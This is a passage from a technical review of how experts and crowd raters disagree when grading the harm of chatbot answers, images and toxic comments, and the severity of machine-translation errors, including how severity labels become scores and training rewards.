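Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most on answers where safety is most important. They measured disagreement as mean absolute deviation, the average distance between each rating and the mean of the three ratings. If two raters agree and the third is one level away, the deviation is 0.44. The deviation was 0.598 for answers that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD.

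Answers that might reinforce hallucinations scored 0.602, slightly higher than those about suicide. The gap between suicide and ADHD is 0.137 of a scale point, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.024 to 0.256. Three people rated each answer on eight factors, giving 24 ratings. If two raters agree on a factor and the third moves one level away from them, the answer's deviation rises by 0.056, so the gap amounts to two or three such moves per answer. Ten risks can be paired in 45 ways, and if the researchers chose this pair after seeing the results, the p-value of 0.022 overstates the evidence for the gap.

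The bigger problem is that these deviations pool all eight factors. Raters could have differed more over suicide answers because they wanted different disclaimers or a warmer tone, without differing any more about severity of harm. A clumsy answer about ADHD will also rarely look lethal, so its harm scores probably sit close to 5, where there is little room to disagree. This bunching lowers the ICC, but it also lowers the mean absolute deviation, so by that measure the raters appear to agree about ADHD.

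The list of the ten answers with the widest disagreement is better evidence. Seven of them concern suicide or self-harm, although those two risks make up only a fifth of all the answers. The list combines all eight factors, but it suggests that psychiatrists disagree sharply about some answers to people in danger, even if the average gap is small.

### Three people, three outlooks

Only one psychiatrist in the study represents each clinical outlook. Rater C differs from Rater A in outlook, but also in experience, patients and presumably how they use a five-point scale, and no analysis of three people can separate the effects of these differences. The researchers also picked the three for their variety, so they may disagree more than psychiatrists generally do. All three nevertheless list a biopsychosocial orientation and cognitive behavioural therapy in their profiles, and the labels "safety-first"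 and "engagement-centred" come from interviews held after the rating.

Explanations that come after the results are easy to fit to them, as the confusion over the harm scale shows. Jafari and colleagues believed that Rater C saw the most harm, and found this consistent with Rater C's emphasis on culture and therapeutic engagement in an interview. The rubric shows that Rater C saw the least harm, but a reader could find that consistent with the same interview, so Rater C's outlook doesn't explain either result. A study could test whether outlook explains ratings by having several psychiatrists declare each outlook in advance, then checking whether they agree more with others who share their outlook than with the rest.

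Missing information about the patient also emerged in the interviews as a source of disagreement. Rater B said that an answer could suit one patient and harm another, and that two raters might picture different patients. A short description of the user might remove some of this disagreement. Suicide risk is also hard to predict. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement did only marginally better than chance, so two psychiatrists with identical values could easily make different guesses about what a patient would do. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure random error, because no rater scored the same answer twice.

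Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that more than 100 psychiatrists split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness in an informal poll, held when the researchers presented the work at the American Psychiatric Association's annual meeting. This makes it less likely that the original three psychiatrists were unusual. But the poll covered only a few examples at a talk about disagreement, so it doesn't show how psychiatrists would divide over a typical set of answers, or why.

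Jafari and colleagues claim only an "existence proof", meaning that in at least one careful study, experts disagreed enough to undermine the combined labels. The evidence supports that claim. One of these psychiatrists' severity scores poorly predicts which of these mostly mild answers another would consider worse. The steady gap on boundaries is far too large to be random error. Disagreement over values is plausibly the main reason for the low agreement on *severity*, but that is still a guess.

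### Nobody's rating

The argument against averaging is strongest on boundaries. When Rater A gives an answer a 4 and Rater C gives it a 2, the average is 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer in an answer that is still mildly over-directive. Neither psychiatrist thinks this describes the answer, so a model trained on the 3 learns a standard that no clinician on the panel holds. Jafari told Stanford HAI that developers end up steering towards "no one's ideal at all", whether they average the ratings of three experts or a thousand.

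More raters would make the average more repeatable. The ICC of 0.406 for three raters is calculated from the single-rater ICC of 0.186, as $3 \times 0.186 / (1 + 2 \times 0.186)$, and it keeps rising as raters are added. But the formula counts every departure from the average view as error. A high ICC would mean that another panel of similar psychiatrists would reach nearly the same average, which could happen even if none of them agreed with it.

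The argument is weaker for severity, because some of the disagreement may come from random error or different guesses about the user, and averaging reduces both. The three raters' averages are also within 0.8 of a point of each other. But averaging can hide serious disagreement about individual answers. Severity ratings of 1, 5 and 5 average 3.67, and so do ratings of 3, 3 and 5, so a developer who keeps only the average can't tell that in the first case one psychiatrist believes the answer could kill someone.

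Jafari and colleagues would average ratings only for the factors on which the experts agree adequately. For the other factors, they would keep each expert's ratings with that expert's declared outlook, and have a person review answers that divide the experts. A crisis line could also give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits its callers. They concede that this weighting wouldn't work for a general-purpose chatbot, because its developer can't know whether the next user is curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger. Even if the ratings aren't averaged, the chatbot has to send one answer, so someone still has to choose between outlooks. Strict boundaries may keep some people from relying on a chatbot too much, but may also drive away people who have no other support.

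## Raters from different social groups: same order, different levels

With only one psychiatrist for each clinical outlook, nobody could tell whether a difference in scores came from the outlook or from a psychiatrist's personal habit of scoring high or low. Larger studies recruit many raters from each social group and compare the groups' scores. Mishra and colleagues, at Google, asked whether members of a higher-scoring group see more harm in the same items or see the same harm and choose higher numbers for it.

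### How large are the differences?

Their analysis uses two public datasets. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes DIVE, in which 637 people judged 1,000 AI-generated images together with their prompts. The raters came in roughly equal numbers from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. They scored each image from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), once for harm to themselves and once for harm to others.

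The other dataset comes from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021). In that study, 17,280 people in the US rated the toxicity of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, also on five levels, with five ratings per comment. Holding other traits constant, the odds of calling a comment at least "moderately toxic" were 1.84 times as high for people to whom religion was very important as for people to whom it was not important, and 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people as for others. If someone would otherwise flag 30% of comments, multiplying the odds by 1.84 raises that to about 44%.

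These odds can't distinguish a group that perceives more toxicity from one that perceives the same toxicity but scores it a level higher. The odds depend on a cutoff in the middle of the scale, and both groups' ratings will cross it more often.

DIVE raters answered two questions, one about harm to themselves and one about harm to others. An earlier paper, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), reports average scores for what are evidently the same ratings. For harm to themselves, Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77. For harm to others, the averages were 1.35 and 1.15, so the gap was about half as large. The gap between women and men was 0.23 for harm to themselves and 0.09 for harm to others. A group that merely preferred higher numbers should have preferred them to a similar degree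 on both questions, so scale use probably isn't the whole explanation.

Group membership still only weakly predicts an individual's rating. The largest gap between ethnic groups was between Black and White raters. A randomly chosen Black rater had a 0.57 probability of scoring an image higher than a randomly chosen White rater, where 0.50 would mean no difference. Raters of the same ethnicity agreed only slightly more than raters overall. Agreement was 0.24 across all DIVE raters, 0.26 among Black raters and 0.27 among White raters. Even in the most cohesive group, Black raters aged 18 to 27, it was only 0.33.

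In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) found something similar when 100 people each rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that the small share for traits is partly due to the study's design, since the prompts ranged from benign to clearly harmful.

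The effects of some traits also change direction between tasks. More educated people gave lower harm ratings in PluriHarms, but in the toxicity dataset, people with advanced degrees were more likely to call a comment toxic than people with only a high school education. A correction for education estimated on one task could therefore make ratings worse on another.

### What the scores can reveal

In the rating model introduced earlier, rater $j$ perceives item $i$ as having severity $V_i^j$ and gives it a score of at least $k$ with probability $M_{jk}(V_i^j)$. The probability of a score of exactly $k$ is the difference between two of these:

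$$P(S_{ij}=k \mid V_i^j) = M_{jk}(V_i^j) - M_{j(k+1)}(V_i^j).$$

If a rater has a 70% chance of giving an image at least a 2 and a 20% chance of giving it at least a 3, the chance of exactly 2 is 50%. Trained raters, who follow written guidelines, answer only "safe" or "unsafe", so the model needs just one probability for each of them.

Scores alone can't distinguish a rater who perceives more harm from one who uses the scale differently. One rater may give an image a 3 because they perceive it as worse than most raters do, while another perceives it as most raters do but needs less harm to give a 3. These two raters can have the same probability of giving every score to every image, in which case collecting more ratings wouldn't tell them apart.

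Mishra and colleagues measure something narrower. Their "responsiveness to severity" is how closely a rater's scores follow a reference that marks each item as a violation or not. They try two references. The first is the trained raters' verdicts. The second uses the scores of everyone outside the group under study, counting scores at or above a cutoff as violations, and they average the results over cutoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

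### The two measures

Let $U=1$ mean that the reference marks an item as a violation, and let $p_s = P(U=1 \mid S=s)$ be the share of violations among the items that received score $s$. **Monotonic precision area** (MPA) measures whether higher scores mean worse items. On a scale from 0 to $K$,

$$\text{MPA} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{s=1}^{K}\sum_{i=0}^{s-1}\left(p_s - \max_{0 \le j \le i} p_j\right).$$

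At each score, the formula compares the share of violations with the highest share found up to each lower score, and adds up the gains. $A$ is the largest possible total, which is 6 for a five-level scale. A negative total counts as 0.

**Weighted recall area** (WRA) measures whether scores separate violations from everything else:

$$\text{WRA} = \sum_{s=0}^{K} P(S<s \mid U=0)\,P(S=s \mid U=1).$$

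This is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen non-violation, with ties not counted as higher. Both measures range from 0 to 1, and their harmonic mean combines them into one figure that is low if either is low.

### A rater who uses only 0 and 4

Suppose the reference marks 30 of 100 images as violations, and a rater gives those 30 a 4 and the other 70 a 0. Every violation scores higher than every other image, so WRA is 1. The share of violations rises from 0 among images scored 0 to 1 among images scored 4, but the published code for MPA skips scores the rater never used. The single rise therefore adds 1 to a total that could have been 6, and MPA is about 0.17. The harmonic mean of WRA and MPA is 0.29.

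Another rater chooses at random between 0 and 1 for each harmless image and among 2, 3 and 4 for each violation. The shares of violations among images scored 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, so both measures equal 1. The images this rater scores 4 are no worse than those scored 2, but the measures can't reflect this because the reference only separates harmless images from violations.

A low MPA can therefore come from scale use alone, which Mishra and colleagues list among its possible causes. A high MPA doesn't prove that a rater notices fine differences in severity. The problem is less extreme in their data than in this example, because the crowd reference has four cutoffs and five trained raters judged each DIVE image. The five verdicts distinguish an image that four raters called unsafe from one that only two did.

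MPA also depends on how common violations are. Suppose a rater gives scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 30% of violations, and to 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of other images. The rater's MPA is 0.60 if half of the images are violations and 0.32 if a tenth are. WRA is 0.73 in both cases.

### Two references, two rankings

With the trained raters as the reference, the DIVE groups made up of Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest MPA, meaning a rise in their scores was a weaker sign that trained raters would object to the image. Their WRA was similar to that of other groups, meaning they separated violations from other images about equally well. With the crowd as the reference, the groups made up of Black raters scored lowest on both measures.

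The two analyses used the same scores and differed only in the reference. A group whose views differ from the majority's will agree less with a reference built from the majority. Black raters had the lowest agreement with people outside their own ethnic group, so the crowd result largely repeats that finding. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd may miss severity as historically marginalised groups perceive it, while the trained raters' guidelines may cover those groups' concerns. This is plausible, but comparing scores can't confirm it.

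The table gives both measures for each ethnic group and type of violation, with the trained raters as the reference.

| Ethnic group | Sexual: MPA | Sexual: WRA | Violent: MPA | Violent: WRA | Bias: MPA | Bias: WRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| South Asian | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
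| East Asian | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Latinx | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

Latinx raters have clearly the lowest MPA on sexual images but one of the highest on bias images, so it would be wrong to call them less responsive in general. Most of the other gaps are small. The paper reports confidence intervals that are all within ±0.01, which looks too narrow. If a group gave 40 of the 450 bias images a score of 4, chance variation in which images those were could move its MPA by 0.03 or more, about as much as the whole range in the bias column.

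The trained raters' guidelines seem to have produced few bias violations, which may explain the low figures for bias. Rare violations lower MPA even when raters are just as good. The trained raters' majority verdict and two automated classifiers all passed 68% of the bias images, compared with 38% of the sexual and 35% of the violent ones. Mishra and colleagues instead attribute the low figures to bias being harder to judge objectively, but WRA, which doesn't depend on how common violations are, is nearly as high for bias as for violence.

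Groups can also differ in order without differing in level. The three generations in DIVE had almost identical average scores for harm to themselves, between 0.96 and 0.97, but on sexual images, MPA was 0.52 for raters aged 44 and over and 0.41 for those aged 28 to 43.

The toxicity dataset has no trained raters, so the only available reference is the crowd, which is about four other people for each comment. MPA was lower in groups for whom religion was important and in LGBTQ+ groups, while raters aged 18 to 24 had the highest harmonic means. All of these groups were more likely than their comparison groups to call a comment toxic, so higher toxicity ratings went with low responsiveness in some groups and high responsiveness in another. Kumar and colleagues suggest that younger people may know the slang and style of attack on these sites better, which could explain why their scores followed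 the reference closely.

Mishra and colleagues recommend choosing the most responsive raters from every group to improve training data, but warn against using the measures to exclude groups. If responsiveness is measured against guidelines, however, this selection favours the members of each group who already agree with those guidelines. The panel would look diverse but lose some of the disagreement it was recruited to capture.

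### Trained raters and the crowd

In their 2024 comparison, Rastogi and colleagues found that for a quarter of the images, most trained raters judged the image safe but the crowd judged it unsafe. The two groups disagreed most about bias. But the trained raters objected to some violent images that the crowd found harmless.

The guidelines may well have gaps on bias, but the comparison was likely to find many disagreements. The researchers favoured images on which the trained raters had split or had rejected the submitter's claim that the image was unsafe. They also used the higher of each rater's two scores, so an image could count as harmful because raters expected it to upset somebody else. They had no demographic information on the trained raters, so they could not separate the effects of training from those of background.

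Differences in scale use can also be mistaken for differences in judgement. White raters gave scores of 3 or 4 least often, and when they did, the trained raters agreed with them more than with any other ethnic group. The researchers suggest that White raters may be better at discerning severity, but a higher cutoff for giving a 3 could produce the same pattern. Suppose two groups rank ten images identically, and the trained raters object only to the worst three. If one group gives a 3 or more to only those three, the trained raters agree with all of its high scores. If the other group has a lower cutoff and gives a 3 or more to the worst six, the trained raters agree with only half of its high scores, even though it ranks severity just as well.

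When rating bias, Black raters were the group that most often gave scores of 2 or higher to images the trained raters considered unsafe. At almost every cutoff, their flags also matched the trained raters' verdicts best. If Black raters had only been quicker to give high scores, their flags would have matched less often, so this match is better evidence that they and the trained raters were looking for similar things.

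### When the order differs

The model assumes that each item has a single true severity, so groups can differ only in their levels and in how noisy their scores are, not in how they order the items. Yet Mishra and colleagues interpret low MPA and WRA as a sign that a group perceives severity differently from the reference, which makes sense only if there is more than one order. Using two references partly allows for this. But each analysis compares everyone with a single order, so a group with a consistent order of its own can get the same low MPA and WRA as a group that rates carelessly.

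People in different countries seem to order harms differently. In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (2021), Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of content. Participants said how much they would fine someone for posting each kind, and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. Rank correlations between countries ranged from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines. The sexualisation of minors ranked 45 places higher in one country than in another.

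Some of this is sampling error, because only about 100 people per country rated each kind of content. Jiang and colleagues also found that countries agreed most about the most and least severe content. Any ranking would produce some of this agreement, because items near the top or bottom have less room to move, but the finding still suggests that a shared order is most reliable at the extremes.

The same survey shows how a scale with a fixed top can hide differences in severity. On a five-point scale of how upsetting the content was, US participants gave child exploitation imagery an average of 4.68 and clickbait-like posts 2.48, a ratio of 1.9. When participants could choose any amount, the ratio was almost 15. Part of this gap arises because the five-point scale starts at 1 instead of 0. Starting it at 0 would raise the first ratio to about 2.5, but most of the gap would remain, which matters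 when a developer turns levels into training penalties.

### DisaBench

The phrase "same order, different levels" best describes a result in *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a Microsoft study of how chatbots can harm disabled people. Many of the harms are easy to miss. In one example, a chatbot tells a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. In another, a chatbot gives a user with agoraphobia, a fear of situations that seem hard to escape, a thorough list of what could go wrong outdoors.

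Four annotators each rated 175 prompts for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Between them, they had lived experience related to mobility, mental health, neurodiversity and low vision. They also rated severity as mild, moderate or severe on three dimensions: how quickly someone needs to respond, the legal consequences, and the harm to the person. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.632 for harmfulness and between 0.43 and 0.56 for the three dimensions. Splitting severity into dimensions, the usual suggestion for harms that one number can't describe, didn't produce higher agreement here. The comparison is rough because the scales had different numbers of levels.

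The annotators' median harmfulness ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but their rankings of the twelve harm categories had a correlation of 0.99. At that level, rankings can differ by only one or two swaps between adjacent categories.

Each category contained at least ten prompts, and averaging over them removes much of the random error but also hides many real disagreements about single prompts. Two annotators could rank the categories identically but order the prompts within each category quite differently. The medians may also exaggerate the difference in levels. About half of the prompts were deliberately adversarial and half were ordinary questions. If ratings cluster at low and high values, a small change in the size of either cluster can move the median from 2 to 4.

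Kim and colleagues also report that each annotator's highest-rated categories matched their own experience of disability. This is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.99, because annotators with different disabilities could hardly have had different categories at the top if the correlation was that high. Outsiders can't resolve the discrepancy because the individual annotations aren't being released, to protect the annotators' privacy.

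These figures are all for prompts, and the annotators agreed much less when they judged the chatbots' answers. Two annotators labelled each of 525 answers harmful or safe, and Cohen's kappa averaged 0.31, ranging from 0.10 to 0.72. Prompts about erasure (ignoring a disability where it is relevant) were rated among the most harmful, but kappa for the answers to them was only 0.18.

Different levels could produce a kappa this low even if the annotators ordered the answers identically. They agreed that 67 answers were harmful and 315 were safe, and disagreed about 143. Kappa would be about 0.36 if the same side had been stricter in every dispute, and about 0.30 if each side had been stricter in half of them. Kappa barely distinguishes these patterns, but they need different remedies, because a common cutoff would resolve all the disputes in the first and only some in the second. A table showing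 who called which answers harmful would distinguish them.

A fifth rater settled the 143 disputes and judged 57 of the answers harmful. The harm rate was 17.5% among the undisputed answers and 23.6% among all 525 after the disputes were settled. The overall rate could have ranged from 12.8%, if the adjudicator had judged every disputed answer safe, to 40%, if they had judged every one harmful. The fifth rater had red-teaming experience but no lived experience of disability and, according to Kim and colleagues, flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the category. An adjudicator with matching experience might well have produced a higher rate.

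## Translation errors: from severity labels to weights and rewards

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have been turning severity labels into numbers for more than a decade. The dominant framework is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of EU research projects that began in 2012. An MQM rater compares a translation with its source, highlights each stretch of text that contains an error (an "error span"), and gives it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A formula then turns the severities into a score.

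Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, wrote the version that most later work follows. They had professional translators annotate English–German and Chinese–English translations, with three raters for each segment (a unit of one or more sentences). The raters chose among three severity levels:

- Major: the error may confuse or mislead the reader, because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in a visible or important place.
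- Minor: the reader would notice the error but wouldn't be misled by it.
- Neutral: the rater would have preferred something else, but it isn't an error.

Many MQM schemes also have a "critical" level for errors worse than major. Freitag and colleagues left it out because its meaning depends on what the translation is for, and because they expected the line between major and critical to be highly subjective, though they didn't test this. Dropping the level removes all disagreement over that line, but a wrong drug dose and a wrong job title can then get the same label.

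Each minor error adds a penalty of 1 point to a segment's score, and each major error adds 5. Minor punctuation errors add only 0.1, and neutral comments add nothing. A "non-translation", a segment so garbled that raters can't pick out separate errors, scores 25. That is also the worst possible score, because raters mark at most five errors per segment.

### Where the 5 came from

The original MQM guidance recommended 1 point for a minor error, 10 for a major one and 100 for a critical one. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors. For each weight, they resampled the data many times to check how stable the ranking of translation systems was. A weight of 5 best balanced keeping the ranking stable with telling systems apart.

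That is a sensible way to choose a weight for ranking systems, but it doesn't measure harm. Nobody asked readers how many awkward phrases they would accept to avoid one misleading sentence, or counted the consequences of either.

The ranking also depends little on the weight. The paper splits each system's score into points from major and minor errors, so readers can recalculate the ranking with other weights. For Chinese–English, the two human translations come first and the same two systems come last whether a major error counts 1, 5 or 10 times as much as a minor one. Only the six systems in between, whose scores are close, change places. Because such different weights produce nearly the same ranking, we can't infer from it how much worse a major error is for a reader.

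### Four points for one label

The weight matters much more for a single segment. *MQM-APE* (2024), a paper on automatic error annotation, gives the example "Please ask, what is the order situation now?" The rater marked "Please ask" as a major mistranslation and "situation" as minor awkward style, so the segment scores 6. If a second rater marked the same two spans but called the first error minor, thinking any reader would recognise a question, the score would be 2. With the older weight of 10, the two scores would be 11 and 2.

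A third rater might overlook "Please ask" and give the segment a 1. Missing a major error therefore changes the score only slightly more than calling it minor does.

Most of these differences disappear when analysts average over a whole test set. The English–German set has 1,418 segments with three ratings each, so one switched label moves a system's score by less than 0.001. But two systems were only 0.02 points apart, so about 20 switched labels would close that gap.

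Rater bias doesn't average out in the same way. The strictest Chinese–English rater gave an average of 6.27 points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50, though some of this gap may come from the documents they were assigned. The averages for the eight machine systems ranged only from 5.03 to 5.85. This bias need not change the ranking, because each rater annotated all ten systems' versions of the same documents, so a strict rater was strict with every system. But if a company released only translations scoring below 5, its decision could depend on which rater it hired.

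The formula has other quirks unrelated to severity. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues point out in *Error Span Annotation* (2024) that repeating a segment doubles its penalty, although the translation's quality hasn't changed. One mistake can also count twice. In a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension", the system used a verb for entering data, which also made the auxiliary verb wrong, and the annotator marked both. If both marks were major, the translation would lose 10 points for one mistake.

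### Finding an error and grading it

Two raters can disagree about an error's severity only if both notice it, and much of the disagreement in MQM arises earlier, over what to mark as an error. *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (2018) calls the framework "notorious" for low agreement and gives an example in which two annotators disagreed about which words a word-order error covered.

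Published agreement figures measure different things. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2024) gives two agreement coefficients for the 2020 English–German annotations, one for whole segments and one for spans. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) uses MQM scores on newer translations to check whether raters agreed on which of two translations was better.

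| What the figure compares | Measure | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole segments (Yan and colleagues) | Cohen's kappa | 0.21 | – |
| Marked spans (Yan and colleagues) | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.46 | – |
| Which translation is better (Song and colleagues) | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.23 | 0.22 |

*MQM-APE* reports pairwise agreement of about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English in the 2021 study. It compares these figures with agreement for methods that don't mark spans, so they presumably describe segment scores. The English–German figures of 0.58 and 0.21 probably differ because they were calculated differently, which is a good reason to say what each measures when quoting it.

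None of these figures measures how often two raters who mark the same error agree on its severity. Song and colleagues come closest, but they compare each rater only with themselves. When two translations of a sentence contained the same error, raters who saw one translation at a time marked the same span in both only 27% of the time for Chinese–English and 45% for English–German. Requiring the same severity too lowered these figures only to 26% and 43%, so raters who marked the same span twice gave it the same severity about 95% of the time or more.

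Individual raters are therefore much more consistent in grading errors than in finding them. They can still disagree with each other, because each may consistently apply a different cutoff for "major".

Kocmi and colleagues had ten professionals with MQM experience annotate English–German translations that another team had already annotated for the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation. The professionals marked 0.53 errors per segment and the earlier team marked 3.37, but both groups rated 33% of their errors as major.

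The two teams disagreed widely about which errors were major, despite the matching percentages. The new team marked about 0.17 major errors per segment and the earlier team about 1.1. The new team can therefore have marked at most about one in six of the earlier team's major errors as major, and must have missed the rest or called them minor. Even so, the two teams ranked 95% of system pairs in the same order.

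Different teams may also have different cutoffs for calling an error major. In the 2021 study, the Chinese–English raters called 72% of mistranslations major, while the English–German raters called only 27% major. Nearly every other category shows a gap in the same direction. The Chinese–English errors may have been worse, because that is the harder task. But different people rated the two language pairs, so the Chinese–English raters may instead have had a lower cutoff.

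A direct test would be to calculate kappa for major versus minor on the errors that both raters marked. This would probably overstate agreement somewhat, because errors that both raters notice are more likely to be obvious.

### What raters change when they look again

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to revise finished error annotations of news translations. The raters could delete or change any marked error and add new ones. The researchers didn't tell them whether the annotations were their own, another rater's or an automatic system's.

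The first figure in each table cell is for Chinese–English and the second is for English–German. All figures are percentages of the number of errors in the earlier annotation.

| What raters did | Own annotations | Another rater's | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted an error | 10.9 / 10.2 | 25.3 / 20.9 | 28.7 / 24.9 |
| Changed an error | 7.8 / 6.4 | 12.8 / 11.7 | 23.3 / 27.6 |
| Kept it as it was | 81.3 / 83.4 | 61.9 / 67.3 | 48.0 / 47.5 |
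| Added a new error | 30.1 / 41.0 | 59.2 / 54.6 | 173.8 / 202.1 |

The "changed" row combines changes to an error's span, category and severity, so it gives only an upper limit on severity changes. Raters changed the severity of at most 8% of the errors they had marked themselves, 13% of those marked by another rater and 28% of those marked by the automatic system. Of the other rater's errors that they didn't delete, they left the severity unchanged in over 80%.

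Raters may leave a label unchanged even if they wouldn't have chosen it themselves, so this result may overstate their agreement, which looks much lower in the other figures. Riley and colleagues tested this by planting false errors in one document per language pair. They chose one or two words that none of the three original raters had marked and labelled them "major". Raters deleted most of these false errors, but kept 13% in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German without changing anything, including the severity. One English–German rater kept 79%. Raters who accept invented major errors this often will probably also accept a doubtful "major" label on a real error.

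The first column helps estimate random error, which the other two studies couldn't do because neither MIT's incident reviewers nor the three psychiatrists rated anything twice. On a second look, the translation raters deleted about a tenth of the errors they had marked and added 30% to 41% more. The true variation is probably larger, because the raters could see their first answers.

Re-annotation raised agreement between separate groups of raters. Riley and colleagues measured this with a character-level F1 score, which compares the characters that two raters marked and gives half credit where the severities differ. Scores were 0.31 to 0.35 for first annotations and 0.36 to 0.39 when both sets had been re-annotated. The researchers attribute the improvement mostly to adding errors that raters had missed the first time. Because the score combines the location of errors with their severity,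 it can't show whether the severity grading itself improved.

Starting from automatic annotations also brought raters closer to the revised human annotations. But suggestions can also raise agreement when they are wrong, because two raters who start from the same wrong suggestion may both leave it in. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), raters who started from error spans suggested by an AI system agreed most with each other and with their own earlier ratings, which the paper links to priming.

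### RATE: five levels instead of two

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) argues that two severity levels are too few now that good systems make mostly subtle errors. Its scheme, RATE, has five levels, from 1 (an issue that native speakers might overlook) to 5 (a critical error). Thirteen professional translators used it to assess 3,976 segments of English–Russian translation from seven machine systems and one human translator. They spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each segment and marked 4.66 errors per segment, compared with 34 seconds and 0.65 errors in the conference's own evaluation.

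The table shows how often the translators used each level and how many penalty points an error at that level receives under two formulas. The RATE score is the sum of the levels. The other formula converts levels 4 and 5 to "major" and levels 2 and 3 to "minor", then applies the usual MQM weights.

| Level | Errors per segment | Points in the RATE score | Points after conversion to MQM |
|---|---|---|---|
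| 5 | 0.75 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |

The translators used the whole scale and placed more than a quarter of the errors at level 3, which Popov and colleagues describe as lying between the traditional major and minor. A two-level system has to label each of these errors major or minor. Under the conversion, moving an error from 3 to 4 raises its penalty from 1 point to 5, while its RATE score rises by only 1.

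The two formulas use the same labels but rank the systems differently. After conversion to MQM, Claude 3.5 is slightly ahead of the human translator, and all eight sets of translations differ significantly from each other. By the RATE score, the human translator is ahead of Claude 3.5, and neither differs significantly from the top system, Dubformer.

The likely reason is that errors of meaning were more severe on average (3.89, against 2.74 for other errors), but the other errors were almost twice as common. Steep weights therefore favour a system that gets the meaning right, and flatter weights favour one that writes well. The human translator had the best fluency score, but Claude 3.5 scored higher than the human on accuracy. Which of them is better depends on how much a reader minds clumsy Russian. That is a value judgement, so more careful labelling can't settle it.

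The study can't show whether raters agree on the five levels, because only one translator rated each segment under RATE. A separate group of evaluators, who used only major and minor, annotated everything three times. Pairs of them overlapped on 59% of errors, but this figure measures overlap in the marked spans, not agreement on severity.

Translators may have used the top of the scale inconsistently. The written instructions describe levels 4 and 5 together, and levels 2 and 3 together, so translators had to decide what separates a 4 from a 5. Freitag and colleagues had removed a similar distinction, between major and critical errors, because they found it too subjective. The choice between 4 and 5 affects the RATE score but not the MQM conversion.

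Having more severity levels also wasn't the main reason the translators found more errors than the conference's raters. The separate group used only two levels and still marked 3.34 errors per segment. It marked almost as many major errors as the RATE translators (1.68 against 1.74), and most of the difference between these two groups was in minor errors. Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of annotators may matter more than the protocol, though they couldn't afford to have the same people use both protocols.

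### Predicted severities as rewards

Human severity labels can also influence how a translation system learns, through models trained to predict them. Riley and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned an automatic annotator on three years of human MQM labels. Such a model can grade every translation that another system produces during training, which would be far too expensive to do with human raters.

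Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, turned error severities into rewards using xCOMET, a model that predicts error spans and grades them minor, major or critical. They used these rewards in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a translation system so that highly rewarded output becomes more likely. Earlier work mostly gave one reward for a whole sentence, but they gave each token (a word or part of a word) its own reward according to the severity of the error it belonged to.

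A "severity map" sets the size of each reward. The researchers compared five maps on English–French translation with NLLB, an existing translation model. COMET22 in the table is an automatic measure of translation quality, and higher scores are better. The first row shows NLLB after ordinary fine-tuning on example translations, before any training on rewards.

| Severity map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET22 |
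|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | – | – | – | – | 86.01 |
| Binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| Reversed MQM | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| The researchers' own | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Reversed own | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

"Reversed" is a slightly misleading name, because correct words earn the most under every map.

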